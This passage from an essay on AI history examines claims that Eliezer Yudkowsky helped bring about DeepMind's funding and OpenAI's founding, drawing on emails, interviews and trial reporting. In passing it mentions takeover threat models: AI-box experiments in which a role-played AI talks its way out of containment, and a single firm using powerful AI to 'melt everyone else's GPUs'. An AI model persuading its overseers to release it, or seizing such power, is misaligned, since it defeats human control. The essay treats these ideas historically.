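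| Hassabis won Thiel over by talking about chess | Hassabis; Mallaby | Hassabis took part |
| Thiel's firm invested about $2 million | Metz and colleagues; Mallaby | Interviews with the people involved |

Thiel and Hassabis could both confirm the introduction, but neither mentions Yudkowsky in the remarks that these writers quote. Hassabis talks about how he prepared, and Thiel about what he saw in Hassabis. The claim is still probably true, because nobody involved seems to have disputed it even though Metz and his colleagues published it in one of the world's most widely read newspapers.

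### Where Legg got his ideas

If Yudkowsky had also shaped what DeepMind set out to do, that would matter more than the introduction. Legg is the founder most likely to have learned from Yudkowsky, but he credits his ideas to other people.

In 2011 Legg said in an interview on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's forum, that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made the forecast more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. This suggests that he did not get the date from the people around Yudkowsky. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he started a PhD on AI in Switzerland.

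Marcus Hutter supervised him there, and Legg traces the technical side of his thinking to Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal intelligent agent. AIXI starts from Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which uses every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. The agent uses those predictions to search through possible actions, and a reward signal marks which results are good.

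No computer can carry out the full calculation. But Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that it taught him a practical lesson: anyone with a good enough predictor has already solved much of the problem of building AGI. In his thesis he defined intelligence as the ability to do well in many different environments, with simpler ones counting for more. DeepMind's first well-known system, which learned to play a range of Atari games, owes more to this way of thinking than to anything in Yudkowsky's essays.

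Yudkowsky might have influenced Legg's view of the dangers instead. Metz and his colleagues write that all three founders had "a connection to" Yudkowsky, without saying what it was, and Legg had won the prize named after the Singularity Institute. In 2009 Legg gave a talk predicting that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 after an intelligence explosion and might be a threat to humanity. Mallaby told Ferriss that this talk led to the founding of DeepMind. The danger of an intelligence explosion was Yudkowsky's main subject by then, but Good had the idea first, so we can't tell from the talk who Legg learned it from. When someone in the audience asked how to stop the threat, a question Yudkowsky had already spent years trying to answer, Legg laughed and repeated it.

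Legg has since moved further from Yudkowsky. He leads DeepMind's work on keeping AGI safe, and in 2023 he put the chance of solving that problem by 2028 at 70%. He argued that research had already dealt with many difficulties early writers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not noticed.

In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, the blogger Zack Davis asks why Yudkowsky influenced the people who built the leading AI companies so much more than Kurzweil did. Davis thinks Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning made futurism credible to engineers. That may be true of many engineers, but Legg had read Kurzweil and changed careers before Yudkowsky wrote the essays.

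### Hassabis and the Singularity crowd

Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". The dates support this, because Mallaby says Hassabis had been obsessed with building powerful AI from the age of 17, which would have been in about 1993, three years before Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity". Thiel told Mallaby that founders like Hassabis tend to have "one company inside them", and that Hassabis would have been happy to build AGI at a university if he could have.

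Mallaby's judgement depends heavily on Hassabis, who may prefer to be seen as a scientist rather than a member of a fringe movement. Mallaby also says Hassabis shared one of the crowd's assumptions, that AI would be safest if a single project built it. Hassabis imagined a group of elite scientists working in a secluded research centre. Mallaby traces this idea to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted child who trains on a space station to save humanity.

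Hassabis also uses the movement's vocabulary now. In a 2026 talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted the phrase that August, as Google announced that he was handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind. But he could have reached that view by watching his own systems improve.

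So Hassabis seems to have gone to the Summit with his plan already made, looking for someone to fund it. Yudkowsky could introduce him to an investor without having taught him anything. Yudkowsky's ideas could have had a more lasting influence, on what DeepMind built and whom it hired, but to show that, a historian would have to point to something the company did differently because its founders had read him. The best candidate is their early concern with safety, but neither Legg nor Hassabis connects it to Yudkowsky in these interviews.

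Yudkowsky's ideas may have influenced the investor instead. By 2010 Thiel had been supporting an institute devoted to superintelligence for years, so he was less likely than most to dismiss a start-up that promised AGI. But his firm had also backed SpaceX, and he liked bets that other investors thought were foolish, so he might have said yes even if he had never heard of Yudkowsky.

### Other ways to reach Thiel

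Hassabis had chosen Thiel as his target long before they met. If he really prepared for a year, he probably wouldn't have given up just because nobody introduced him. Once he and Thiel were at the same conference, several of Legg's contacts at the institute could have introduced them, or Hassabis could have introduced himself, as Tallinn later did to him.

Reaching Thiel would have been harder without the conference. The founders lived in Britain, and Thiel's partners barely thought of London as a source of technology companies. A year of preparation also suggests that Thiel was not easy to reach. The Summit put him in the same place as people who wanted to build AGI, which few other events in 2010 would have done. Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the Summit's name in 2012. Davis remarks that nobody has heard of the event since, which suggests that the institute's staff had been good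 at running it.

Yudkowsky therefore deserves more credit for founding the institute behind the Summit than for making the introduction. He shares that credit with the staff who organised the conference and with Thiel, who helped pay for it.

### What the first $2 million was worth

Metz and his colleagues put the investment at £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. Mallaby puts it at $2 million, at a $4 million valuation that gave Founders Fund half the company. Google paid about $650 million for DeepMind in early 2014, more than 160 times that valuation.

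Not long after the sale, DeepMind's staff cost $260 million a year, according to a passage by Mallaby that Blockworks quotes. Thiel's first investment would have covered about three days of that. In 2010, though, it was enough to hire people and start work, and the founders were building their system by that autumn.

They had few other offers. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis recalls that almost nobody was working on AI in 2010 and everyone thought it was a dead end. Mallaby told his audience at the book launch that there was "no plan B" and nobody else crazy enough to invest. He is less absolute in his book, where he writes that the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor before Thiel was David Gammon. Gammon was an eccentric financier who saw a religious side to AGI and described it as finding "God's algorithm". He might have paid for a smaller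 start.

Thiel's backing also brought in other money. About two years later, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference run by Thiel's fund, and Musk soon invested. According to Mallaby, Musk then boasted about his stake to Larry Page of Google, who became interested in buying DeepMind.

Founders Fund grew more doubtful as the sums got larger. Its partners kept asking what the product would be, and at the last minute it declined to lead the third round, though it still invested. Tallinn's fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. By then Hassabis was spending half his time raising money, which he hated.

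Investors might have started backing AI without Thiel, but not for another two years. In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed how well a neural network could recognise objects in photographs. They then auctioned themselves to big technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. After that, a team like DeepMind's would have found it much easier to raise a first $2 million, but it would have been starting from nothing when Google was already competing for the same researchers.

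## Sam Altman's 2023 statement, checked against OpenAI's early records

Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, and less than two years later Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI to compete with it. Altman was then running Y Combinator, which invests in startups. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Musk has since sued Altman, and the case has made public many of the emails they exchanged while planning the lab.

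### What Altman wrote, and when

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter, in a post that Smoking Robot reproduced, that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". As examples, he wrote that Yudkowsky certainly "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (well beyond what most people would discuss seriously), and "was critical in the decision to start openai, etc."

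Altman marked the ranking as an opinion with "IMO", but he called the examples certain.

Altman also treated people's interest in AGI as evidence that Yudkowsky had accelerated its development. That follows only if the people who became interested went on to help develop AGI or fund it.

Altman wrote the post nine weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his announcement of 30 November 2022, reprinted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". ChatGPT became a huge success within weeks. Before that, few people outside the field had any reason to care who had accelerated AGI.

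On 5 December, five days after the launch, Yudkowsky told Altman on Twitter, "So far as I can remember, we've never met." He added that he was curious which other heroes Altman had in mind, so Altman had presumably just mentioned meeting his heroes. Late in February, Altman posted a photo of himself with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. Smoking Robot wasn't sure the photo was real, but if it was, the two men had met by then.

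If Yudkowsky remembered correctly, he can't have persuaded Altman in person to start OpenAI. Any influence he had on Altman in 2015 must have come through his writing, messages or other people.

### How Altman became interested in AGI

In his 2014 blog post *AI*, Altman told readers that artificial intelligence was probably the technology trend they were wrongly ignoring. He thought AGI might work and that, if it did, it would be "the biggest development in technology ever". He named two people, neither of them Yudkowsky. One was Nick Sivo, whom he quoted on how hard it is to reverse-engineer a brain.

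The other was Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had worked at Google. Ng believed that all learning might come from a single algorithm, because the part of the brain that handles sound can also learn to handle sight. If engineers could find that algorithm, they might write programs that learn almost anything. This is an argument that AGI is possible, and it doesn't obviously draw on the work of Yudkowsky, who was better known for arguing that AGI would be dangerous.

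Altman hardly mentioned danger in 2014. He wondered whether people would want to build conscious machines, and he hoped computers would get very good at doing things and humans very good at thinking.

By early 2015 he was much more worried. Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) opens by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine could kill people without hating them. It might do so to get the resources they were using, much as people kill bacteria by washing their hands, without any ill will. He thought that survival would help a machine achieve many other goals, and that self-improving software could make progress "go vertical" after years of seeming slow.

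These are the same ideas as orthogonality, instrumental convergence and recursive self-improvement, although Altman used only the last term. Yudkowsky had been writing about all three for years, but Altman recommended Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Altman called Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

Altman also recalled learning, as a student in Stanford's AI lab, that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. His undergraduate adviser had been excited by the idea that only one algorithm might be left to find. So Altman's interest in AI went back at least to university, and he gave his teachers some of the credit for it.

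The sequel, on the same page of Altman's blog as *Technology predictions*, contains traces of Yudkowsky's ideas. In it, Altman asked governments to regulate superhuman AI. Companies would show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, they might have to work on computers with no network connection, and a human would have to approve each round of self-improvement. Altman doubted that these precautions would stop anything except accidents, because humans would always be the weak link. He referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments".

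The best-known of those experiments are Yudkowsky's. In the early 2000s he played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade another person, by typing, to let him out. He reported that he sometimes succeeded. Altman may have read about this on Yudkowsky's website, but Bostrom also discusses boxed AIs, so the reference could have come from *Superintelligence*.

At the end Altman thanked seven people, "especially" Dario Amodei, for reading drafts of the two posts. Another of the seven, Luke Muehlhauser, was running MIRI at the time. Amodei and a third reader, Holden Karnofsky, had taken part in the 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn about whether Yudkowsky's institute deserved support.

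So by early 2015 Altman was showing his writing on AI to the head of Yudkowsky's institute. That makes indirect influence much more likely than it would seem from the missing citation. But Karnofsky and Amodei had been sceptical of the institute, and they could have told Altman as much about what was wrong with Yudkowsky's arguments as about what was right.

Altman may also have preferred to cite Bostrom, an Oxford professor, because he was addressing readers who thought the subject was absurd. Huw Price had already shown how much it can matter who makes the argument. Bostrom had written a chapter on the ethics of AI with Yudkowsky, and he discussed Yudkowsky's proposals in *Superintelligence*. Someone who learned about the danger from Bostrom was therefore learning partly from Yudkowsky, whether or not they knew it.

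All this is consistent with Altman being interested in AGI before he became afraid of it, and with Yudkowsky contributing to that fear, mostly indirectly. In 2023 Altman said something slightly different, that Yudkowsky got people interested in AGI in the first place. Altman may have read Yudkowsky years earlier, but his posts from the time don't show it.

Altman was also speaking for other people when he wrote "many of us". Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the two students who went to Google with Geoffrey Hinton after their 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. He was already a leading AI researcher when OpenAI recruited him, so he didn't need Yudkowsky to tell him that AI might work, whatever first drew him to the field.

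Two of Altman's co-founders were not sure how much he cared about AGI. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, asked him in an email whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a guide to the trial exhibits in The Verge, includes the exchange. Sutskever and Brockman wrote the email during a fight over who would be chief executive, so it is better evidence that they distrusted Altman than of what he wanted.

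### Why the founders said they started OpenAI

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains most of the emails about OpenAI's founding, released through the lawsuit and by the company. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes an interview Altman gave to the journalist Steven Levy around the launch. In spring 2026, Altman and Musk both testified before a jury in Oakland, California, about how the company began. Fortune (2026) covered Musk's testimony, and *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) covered Altman's.

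| Date | Speaker | Setting | Reason given for starting OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Email to Musk | Someone will build AI anyway, and it would be better if Google weren't first |
| November 2015 | Musk | Email to Altman | To spread strong AI widely, unlike DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" |
| December 2015 | Altman | Interview with Levy | AI should be about "individual empowerment", without a single all-powerful entity |
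| April 2016 | Musk | Email to an aide | No one company or person should control AI |
| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | Email to Musk and Altman | To avoid an "AGI dictatorship" |
| February 2023 | Altman | Twitter | Yudkowsky was critical in the decision |
| April 2026 | Musk | Testimony | Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist" |
| May 2026 | Altman | Testimony | Partly that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions |

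Altman's tweet is the only entry that names Yudkowsky, and the only one that attributes the decision to an adviser or writer rather than to a danger or a rival.

Altman first proposed the project to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and recruit many of the field's top 50 or so people. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would be paid as if they worked at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

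Altman's reasoning depended on three beliefs: that advanced AI was dangerous enough to make stopping it worth considering, that nobody could stop it, and that a careful group would do better than Google. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could have given him the first. The other two were judgements about politics and about Google, and he could have reached them without reading either man.

A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would build the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be a "first-class requirement". Altman proposed five people to govern the lab, including himself, Musk, Bill Gates and Dustin Moskovitz, who later became a large donor to MIRI. He had also been preparing a public letter calling for regulation, but he now wanted to get the lab going before releasing it. Musk replied,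 "Agree on all."

The plan kept some of the caution of Altman's blog posts. In October he proposed that he and Musk start a "Safety Board" with a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk's objections were to the lab's legal form and its dependence on Y Combinator. OpenAI has published his suggestion that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better.

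Musk had his own reasons for alarm. He testified that OpenAI essentially came out of an argument with Page, who thought Musk was wrong to put humanity's survival above AI's. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk told the jury that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time. He had also invested in DeepMind and knew what Demis Hassabis was trying to do. In November 2015 he told Altman that AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" and that "action should follow belief", even if that meant less time for SpaceX and Tesla.

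The founders grew more worried about DeepMind. On the day they announced OpenAI, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired, and he asked Musk for permission to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. The following February, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The private emails from 2015 are better evidence than the testimony, because by 2026 each man was trying to win a lawsuit. Musk was seeking more than $130 billion, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Musk vs. Altman*, and Altman wanted the jury to see Musk as someone who couldn't be trusted with control. But they had written to each other about the fear of a single owner of AGI before they fell out, so neither can have made it up for the trial. The launch announcement is less useful, since Musk told Altman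 that its whole point was to attract talent.

None of the 2015 emails in the compilation mentions Yudkowsky or MIRI. This is only weak evidence against a large direct role, because lawyers were looking for messages about money and promises, not about which authors the founders had read. Fortune also reports that Altman and Musk spent weeks discussing their fears about AI, and there is no transcript of those conversations.

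### A plan that Yudkowsky's argument counts against

Altman hoped to make AI safe by having many people hold AI systems of roughly equal strength, which would have been an odd lesson to take from Yudkowsky. Brockman explained the idea to a Wired fact checker in March 2016, writing that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

That works only if the systems stay roughly equal. In a hard takeoff, the first AI to improve itself quickly would leave the others behind, and it wouldn't matter how many people owned weaker ones. Yudkowsky took that possibility very seriously. He also thought an AI would be dangerous to everyone, including its owner, unless its makers had worked out how to give it the right goals.

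Scott Alexander made this objection six days after the launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Alexander was a psychiatrist who had long written for Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong. Altman had warned that a single superhuman AI would be a disaster if "Dr. Evil" got hold of it. Alexander answered that if anyone, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superintelligence, that would be more than humanity had any right to expect. He thought the founders should have been worrying about whether anyone could control the machine instead of arguing about who would use it.

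On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. He accurately summarised the objection that if there was a hard takeoff, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI.

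Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, if only to help with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI's founders therefore knew the argument about hard takeoffs within a few weeks of starting, and probably earlier, since Altman had described sudden self-improvement in his blog post. They took it as a reason to publish less later on, but not to stop building. Sutskever did not discuss in his reply how to make a safe AI easier to build than an unsafe one.

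### Could Yudkowsky still have been critical?

Yudkowsky could have influenced the decision to start OpenAI without giving the founders their plan. His arguments may have helped convince Altman and Musk that AGI was possible and that it posed the danger OpenAI was supposed to address. Both men had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so Bostrom is the obvious link between them and Yudkowsky.

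Altman could have picked up Yudkowsky's ideas without meeting him, through people who had. Muehlhauser had read Altman's drafts. Peter Thiel, who had funded Yudkowsky's institute for years, was a part-time partner at Y Combinator, and Altman told Musk in June 2015 that Thiel was "very involved" there. Neither connection proves that Altman discussed Yudkowsky with either man.

Yudkowsky may also have influenced OpenAI's founding indirectly, through DeepMind. He probably introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, whose money helped to get it started, and Musk and Altman then founded OpenAI partly because they were afraid of DeepMind. If DeepMind needed that introduction to exist, OpenAI arguably did too. This could have happened even if none of them agreed with Yudkowsky about anything. Altman's post doesn't explain what he meant by "critical", but if he meant this, he counted Yudkowsky's help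 to DeepMind twice.

The chain is also weaker than it looks, because Google might have frightened Altman just as much without Hassabis. Altman was worried about Google in his first email, and Google had hired Hinton and Sutskever before it bought DeepMind.

Altman gave Musk even more credit that same month. "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", he wrote in a text message to Musk, which Roytburg quotes from the trial evidence. Much in the emails supports this. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. He offered to phone any recruit who was wavering, and he wrote most of the opening of the launch announcement. Testifying in 2026, Altman called Musk a "critical contributor", almost the same phrase he had used about Yudkowsky.

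Musk and Yudkowsky could both have been critical to OpenAI's founding, since an event can have many necessary causes. Emails document what Musk did, but the claim about Yudkowsky depends almost entirely on Altman's word. It may still be true, since Altman had no need to share credit for his company with a man who wanted it to stop. A letter or diary entry from before December 2015 in which Altman discussed Yudkowsky's arguments would be stronger evidence than later tweets.

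### "More than anyone else"

The claim that Yudkowsky accelerated AGI more than anyone else is harder to test, because Altman didn't say how he was measuring. OpenAI's founders did discuss what limits progress in their emails. In February 2016 Musk told his co-founders he was surprised the field was taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts. Sutskever replied that this was only one of several unsolved problems. He wrote that AI researchers still lacked key ideas, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". He considered large computer clusters worth having but less important.

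If Sutskever was right, the best way to speed up AGI was to bring more talented people into the field. Altman says Yudkowsky did this, which would make the ranking more plausible even though Yudkowsky never built a leading AI system.

Within two years, though, the founders were worrying more about money. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, agreed, telling Musk that cutting-edge work was "unfortunately expensive" and that OpenAI could not raise enough to compete seriously with an $800 billion company. Yudkowsky did little to help anyone fund such work, apart from helping DeepMind find Thiel.

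A ranking also has to account for the other people involved early on. If Yudkowsky gets credit for what DeepMind and OpenAI achieved because he influenced how they began, then Thiel should get credit for the funding and Hassabis for the plan. Hinton trained the man who became OpenAI's chief scientist, and Musk and Altman themselves have strong claims. Several people can be critical to the same company, so being critical doesn't show that Yudkowsky did more than all the others, and Altman didn't compare him with any of them.

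In 2015, Altman believed AI was coming whatever anyone did. This is consistent with saying that Yudkowsky sped it up, since an inevitable event can still happen sooner or later. On that view, though, Yudkowsky can be credited only with bringing the date forward, and Altman has never given a figure for how much.

### What Altman has said since

When Altman testified about OpenAI's origins in May 2026, he talked about control of the company. He recalled that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen if he controlled OpenAI and then died, and that Musk said control should perhaps pass to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien do not mention Yudkowsky in their account of the day. The lawsuit was about Musk's dealings with the company, so the lawyers had little reason to ask about Yudkowsky's essays.

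One of Yudkowsky's ideas did come up that October. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals people in the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips companies use to train AI. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) describes this as a company becoming powerful enough to shut out every competitor.

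In 2022 Yudkowsky had used melting all the world's GPUs as an example of what the first group with a powerful and obedient AI might do to stop anyone else from building one that would kill everybody. The Information lists him among the topics of its article, but either Altman or the reporters could have brought him up, so the listing doesn't show that Altman gave him credit. The choice of words does suggest that Altman was still thinking about the problem partly in Yudkowsky's terms eleven years after writing to Musk.

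It is also the outcome OpenAI's founders said they wanted to prevent. In 2015 Altman told Levy that AI should be available to everyone and not become "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

### How the remark changes in retelling

Smoking Robot's newsletter was already changing the meaning of Altman's post in February 2023. Its writer said Altman credited Yudkowsky with "helping to create the move toward artificial general intelligence". That is weaker than Altman's claim that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. The paraphrase also leaves out "IMO" and the separate claims about DeepMind and OpenAI. The writer printed the post underneath, so the newsletter's readers could see what was missing.

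The newsletter also presented the remark as Altman having "fired back" at Yudkowsky, who had just warned on the Bankless podcast that AI would soon kill everyone. But the post about accelerating AGI can't have been a response to the podcast, because Altman wrote it earlier in the month, before the podcast came out. The photograph could have been, since it came a few days afterward.

The writer added that Yudkowsky seemed to want nothing to do with the move toward AGI. That was true by 2023, but he founded his institute to speed AI up, and that was his aim for the first few years of his career. Readers who don't know this will take Altman's remark as pure irony, with Yudkowsky getting credit for the opposite of what he intended.

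## When credit is meant as blame

Altman's remark is an accusation to anyone who shares Yudkowsky's present views. If AGI is going to kill everyone, the person who did most to bring it closer has done more harm than anyone else alive, whatever he intended. Someone who expects AGI to cure diseases and make the world rich would say the same person deserves thanks. Both assume that AGI is arriving sooner because of Yudkowsky, and they can argue about whether he should be proud or ashamed without checking whether that is true.

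Peter Thiel blames Yudkowsky for the opposite. He wants technology to advance faster, and he has spent several years telling audiences that Yudkowsky is holding it back. He and Altman can't both be right about Yudkowsky's overall effect, but they could both be partly right, since Yudkowsky's writing may have drawn some people into AI and made others want to stop it.

### Thiel's break with the institute

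In 2013 Thiel was still on good terms with Yudkowsky's circle. That year he spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit, according to the LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many of them consider AI risk a high priority.

His doubts seem to have begun soon afterwards. In the Oxford Union talk of January 2023, transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends*, he recalled that by 2015, when he had got back in touch with people from the institute, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast as before. He said the place had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", and he began to suspect that they had become Luddites.

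Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022 settled the matter for Thiel. He read part of it aloud to the students and joked that people who weren't going to try very hard didn't deserve to die with much dignity. He treated the post as a strange change of mood and didn't explain, in that part of his remarks, why he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to despair of solving the alignment problem.

### The warning to Altman

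Later in 2023, Thiel took his complaint to Altman at a private dinner in Los Angeles. Keach Hagey described the conversation in The Wall Street Journal, and The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* summarises Hagey's report. Thiel told Altman that he didn't understand how Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". Altman dismissed the idea that the "AI safety people" might take over and pointed to Elon Musk's departure in 2018. He presumably meant that OpenAI had already lost one prominent person who worried about AI safety and had carried on.

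Shortly after the dinner, OpenAI's board fired Altman, which made Thiel look prophetic. But if Thiel meant that half the staff would side with Yudkowsky against the company, he was badly wrong. So many employees threatened to leave that the board had to take Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, was surprised by how much support Altman had. An employee could believe that AI might kill everyone and still want Altman in charge.

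Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, accepts that the dinner took place. In *OpenAI #12*, he calls Thiel's story false and paranoid, and says that it had nothing to do with the firing. He reads Hagey's report as showing that the board acted because Altman had misled its members. For example, Altman had told them that OpenAI's joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner found that it had approved only one. The Decoder takes the same reporting as support for the view that AI safety was central. The two readings overlap, because Altman allegedly misled people about safety review, among other things.

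Mowshowitz also suggests that stories like Thiel's fed Altman's suspicion of people worried about AI, and that this suspicion led Altman to try to force Toner off the board. If he is right, exaggerating Yudkowsky's influence contributed more to the crisis than the influence itself did, but Mowshowitz is guessing at Altman's motives.

### From Luddites to legionnaires

Thiel explained his objections more fully in February 2024, on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler (2024). He compared the rationalists around Berkeley, where MIRI is based, to Calvinists who think people are too depraved to reason. He said they present themselves as clear thinkers but inwardly believe that the mind is "all just spaghetti code" and that the most anyone can hope to be is "a little bit less wrong". The last phrase was a dig at Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong.

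Thiel also made a more serious argument to Cowen about what it would take to stop AI. He said that some apocalyptic fears about AI deserved attention, but that a government can't control a technology everywhere unless it knows who has the computers, what they are running, and how to punish people who refuse to cooperate. He summarized a 2019 essay by Nick Bostrom as calling for effective global government, effective policing and worldwide control of computing, which sounded to him "at least as scary as the AI". He thought a would-be dictator could take power by talking constantly about the end of the world, because frightened people will accept a great deal from anyone who promises them peace and safety.

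Bostrom's essay said that if some invention makes it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation, humanity has two bad options: accept very intrusive government or live with the danger. Thiel is right that a ban on AI would need international enforcement, and MIRI itself calls for an international agreement. But he didn't give Cowen any reason to think that the danger from AI is smaller than the danger from the government that would prevent it.

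Six months later, on Joe Rogan's podcast, Thiel sounded almost resigned. He said he disliked the effective altruists and the "luddites", but "I think this time around they are winning the arguments". He expected governments to regulate or outlaw AI as they had nuclear power and new drugs, and he blamed the industry for this. If its best story ended with people sent to the glue factory like old horses, he said, he would probably want to become a Luddite too. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* reproduces the exchange, and its author was pleased to see an investor in AI companies concede so much.

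The would-be dictator Thiel had described to Cowen was the Antichrist of the Bible, and in 2025 Thiel linked Yudkowsky to that figure by name. In June he told the columnist Ross Douthat, as quoted in The New World, that people's default answer to every existential risk was "one-world governance". On 15 September he opened a series of private lectures in San Francisco by describing the Antichrist of the 21st century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science. "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer," he added, meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports the quotation from recordings that The Washington Post reviewed. In the second lecture, according to Reason (2025), Thiel demoted Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg to "legionnaires of the Antichrist", who argue for a world government to stop science.

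Thiel widened his attack in 2026. At the Aspen Ideas Festival that summer, he claimed that Pope Leo XIV's support for regulating AI made the pope an unwitting agent of the Chinese Communists (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*). That autumn, he told a closed lecture in Nashville that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI" (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). He named Yudkowsky again at another Nashville lecture on 12 October. According to an attendee's hostile account, he argued that people like Yudkowsky have crippled progress in AI and in exotic financial instruments (VisuNews, 2026, *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*).

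A writer for Fortune (2026) objected that Thiel "elevates a policy disagreement into a cosmic one" by treating AI safety researchers as soldiers of an apocalyptic figure. Other critics pointed out that his Antichrist looks much like the people who want to regulate his own businesses. These objections are reasons to be wary of Thiel, and his claims about Yudkowsky also have factual problems.

Yudkowsky doesn't want to stop all science. In March 2023, the day after Time published his call for a moratorium on large AI training runs, he told an interviewer that he would exempt AI built only for biology and not trained on text from the internet. He hoped biologists would find ways to make people smart enough to solve the problems he couldn't.

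There is also little sign that Yudkowsky has crippled AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which their models gain new abilities, and Altman and Musk backed him. Tuddenham notes that this puts Thiel at odds with the people who build AI. They would have little reason to discuss a slowdown if someone had already stopped AI development. Thiel could reply that the call shows how far Yudkowsky's ideas have spread, and he may be right, but Amodei, Altman and Musk all lead companies that are still building AI.

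### How Yudkowsky has answered

Yudkowsky accepts part of what others say about him. He and Nate Soares acknowledge the DeepMind introduction in their book and have mixed feelings about it at best. He has been less forthcoming about a role in OpenAI. He told Altman only one relevant thing in public, two months before the 2023 remark, which was that he didn't remember ever meeting him.

By 2021, Yudkowsky had written on Twitter that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nobody involved in the launch had done anything else of comparable importance, and that their lives would amount to their share in that harm plus "a rounding error". He was referring to Musk, in a thread about how much respect billionaires deserve.

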